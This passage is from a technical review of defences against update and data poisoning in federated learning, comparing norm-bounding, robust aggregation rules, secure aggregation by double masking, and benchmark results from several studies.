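The case for simple defences is much stronger once the server limits the length of each update. Norm-bounding shortens any update $g$ that is longer than a limit $\tau$, then averages as usual:

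$$g \leftarrow g\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

This is centred clipping with the reference point fixed at zero. If three clients send 0.9, 1.1 and −32 and the limit is 1.2, the server changes −32 to −1.2, and the average is 0.27 instead of −10. With the same limit and 1,000 clients, one attacker could contribute at most 0.0012 to the average in either direction.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, at the shares of attackers they consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point under norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. This mostly held with 1% attackers too. When 0.1% of clients poisoned their updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

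Norm-bounding takes little more computation than averaging, whereas Multi-Krum would have to compare 12.5 million pairs of updates in a round of 5,000 phones. Limiting how many examples each client may use was enough to defend against data poisoning. The app on the phone can enforce this limit because a data-poisoning attacker does not control the app.

When 0.1% of clients are attackers and they take part as often as other clients, excluding them reduces traffic by at most 0.1%.

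When the participants are organisations, Shejwalkar and colleagues regard update poisoning as impractical, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They tested only data poisoning by a small share of the organisations' own users, and plain averaging withstood it. A hospital's software could still corrupt all of its updates by accident, and excluding that hospital could help.

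### Replies and later tests

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, object that tests with so few attackers leave the effect of larger groups unclear. Their benchmark, FLPoison, runs 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every round includes all 20 to 50 clients, of which 10% to 48% are attackers. The table gives averages over eight update-poisoning attacks and over seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors. FLTrust is the rule that uses the server's own clean data.

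| Rule | Accuracy under update poisoning, MNIST (%) | The same, CIFAR-10 (%) | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST (%) | The same, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Norm-bounding | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

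Norm-bounding improves accuracy under update poisoning but barely affects targeted attacks, since a backdoor does not need an unusually large update. With non-IID data, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of around 80% under update poisoning, while the next best rules averaged about 66%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

These results are compatible with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who tested far smaller shares of attackers and no backdoors. The disagreement is mainly about which attackers a real system will face. The benchmark also cannot show whether excluding clients helps, because every client takes part throughout.

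On Stack Overflow, Khan and colleagues found that plain averaging was substantially damaged when 20% of clients were attackers, while fewer than 2% had no measurable effect. (Shejwalkar worked on both papers.) *XFED* (2026) shows that a large population is no protection by itself. Attacks still worked when the server selected 100 clients per round from a population of 10,000, of which 20% were malicious. The paper suggests that some rounds may have contained few or no attackers, but the chance of a round with none is about two in ten billion. Phone systems are safer mainly because an attacker is unlikely to control a large share of the phones.

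Backdoors remain a threat with fewer attackers. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested them with 1% to 10% attackers, unequal devices and unreliable connections. They selected ten of 100 clients at random and used plain averaging without a defence. Several backdoors that worked almost every time under ideal conditions became erratic, especially on tables of shopping and hospital records. Several still succeeded often on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. One attack on the shopping data worked well at a particular share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, so an operator would probably have noticed.

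New tests have also weakened some of the evidence for exclusion. FLDetector found every attacker on FEMNIST in its original experiments. But when Khan and colleagues tested it with 300 FEMNIST clients and slightly altered the images or labels of the 60 malicious ones, it missed all 60. They then designed an attack in which the attacker works out the server's prediction and adds a harmful change about as large as an honest client's usual prediction error. FLDetector never caught this attack on FEMNIST, and on other datasets it generally missed some attackers and removed honest clients. The attack requires seeing honest clients' updates, which would be difficult in practice.

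The same researchers found that FedRecover was less necessary when clients take many training steps per round. In one test with 40 rounds of real client training, the model reached about 80% accuracy when the server retrained it from scratch and about 76% when the server used FedRecover.

Little of this research has reached the available software. Of 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues list, three offer robust aggregation rules such as Krum. Seven offer secure aggregation, which makes such rules hard to use.

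### Secure aggregation

Tijani and colleagues point out that a server can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a client's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, build on the standard method, double masking. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 5 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, the clients send

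$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A: } & 0.9+5-2=3.9\\
\text{B: } & 1.0-5+7=3.0\\
\text{C: } & 1.1+2-7=-3.9
\end{aligned}$$

The masks cancel, so the total is 3.0, the sum of the three updates. Real masks come from such a wide range that each upload looks like random noise.

If C loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits the key to its masks into pieces beforehand and gives one to each of the other clients. A set number of clients can rebuild the key together, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. Each client also adds a second mask of its own, so a server that falsely declares a client missing still cannot read that client's update. These steps require extra messages, and the protocol of Liao and colleagues needs six exchanges per training round.

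If B sends −32 instead of 1.0, the total becomes −30. The server can tell that something is wrong but not which client is responsible. Because it cannot see individual updates, it cannot apply Krum, the median or norm-bounding, or judge any client by its update. Clients can reduce the norm of their own updates before masking them, but an attacker that crafts its own updates will skip that step.

Secure aggregation and robust aggregation also rely on opposite assumptions about whom to trust. Liao and colleagues distrust the server but assume that clients do not send false data, while most robust rules are designed for untrusted clients and a reliable server.

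### Filtering without seeing every update

Several methods give up some privacy, or some ability to identify attackers:

| Method | What the server sees | Can it exclude one client? |
|---|---|---|
| One sum per round | The sum and the resulting model | Not directly, since a bad round casts suspicion on every client in it |
| Sums of small groups | One sum per group | Yes, after many rounds in changing groups |
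| Geometric median computed from sums | Several weighted sums | No |
| Fingerprints | A short summary of each client's model | Yes, but a client can forge its summary |
| Filter in protected hardware | The verdicts and the final sum | Yes |

The conflict is clearest in Gouge's grouping method, described earlier, where smaller groups make an attacker easier to find but give clients less privacy. In a group of two, a client that reveals its own update to the server also reveals its partner's.

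The server can compute a geometric median without seeing individual updates, as Tijani and colleagues mention. It sends out an initial estimate, and each client gives its update a smaller weight the farther the update is from that estimate. Through secure summation, the server receives only the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the weights. It divides the first by the second to get a better estimate, then repeats the process. Each repetition requires another secure sum, and an attacker can report a false weight that the server cannot check.

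LiBRA's fingerprints summarize each client, so the server could use them to choose clients and then apply secure aggregation to the chosen updates. However, the published version of LiBRA still has every client upload its parameters.

Protected hardware is a sealed part of a processor that even the server's operator cannot read. A filter inside it could examine every update and release only the sum and its decisions to accept or reject each update. Clients would have to trust the hardware, and the operator would still learn from the decisions whose updates are unusual, which may reveal something about those clients' data. Chen and colleagues list one platform that supports such hardware.

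### Small datasets, few clients and many attackers

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences. About 30% used only MNIST, half used IID data, and 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24% tested the cross-device setting.

MNIST is a particularly weak test because a defence can do almost nothing and still score very well on it. When 20% of clients attacked the trimmed mean, accuracy with federated averaging fell by less than one percentage point on MNIST, while it fell by as much as 50 points on CIFAR-10.

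Results also depend on how experimenters simulate non-IID data. One common method sorts clients into groups and gives each group similar data, so every client has others with similar data. A Dirichlet split instead varies the data from client to client. On Fashion-MNIST, under the same attack and with the strongest skew tested for each method, the trimmed mean reached 75% accuracy with grouped clients and 59% with a Dirichlet split. Filters that look for isolated updates probably reject fewer honest clients in experiments with grouped clients than they would in practice.

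Only 4% of the papers reported accuracy for individual clients. The rest could miss much of the harm from excluding an honest client with rare data.

Recent papers often have the same limits. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) uses 20 clients, a realistic number for the banks and hospitals it is about. But its attack is crude, with five clients reversing and doubling their updates, and its results cover accuracy, F1-score and loss. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) simulates 20 to 100 clients on two graphics cards, with 20% to 90% of them Byzantine, and compares methods by accuracy and F1-score. These metrics would not show the benefit of a method that halved network traffic without changing the model.

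When researchers do measure time, they often measure only the server's share. Zhang and colleagues found that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging on MNIST. Such ratios can be misleading because averaging takes almost no time. In tests by Muñoz-González and colleagues, Multi-Krum took 4.5 seconds per round, which would be at most 4% of a two- to three-minute round in a federated system running on phones.
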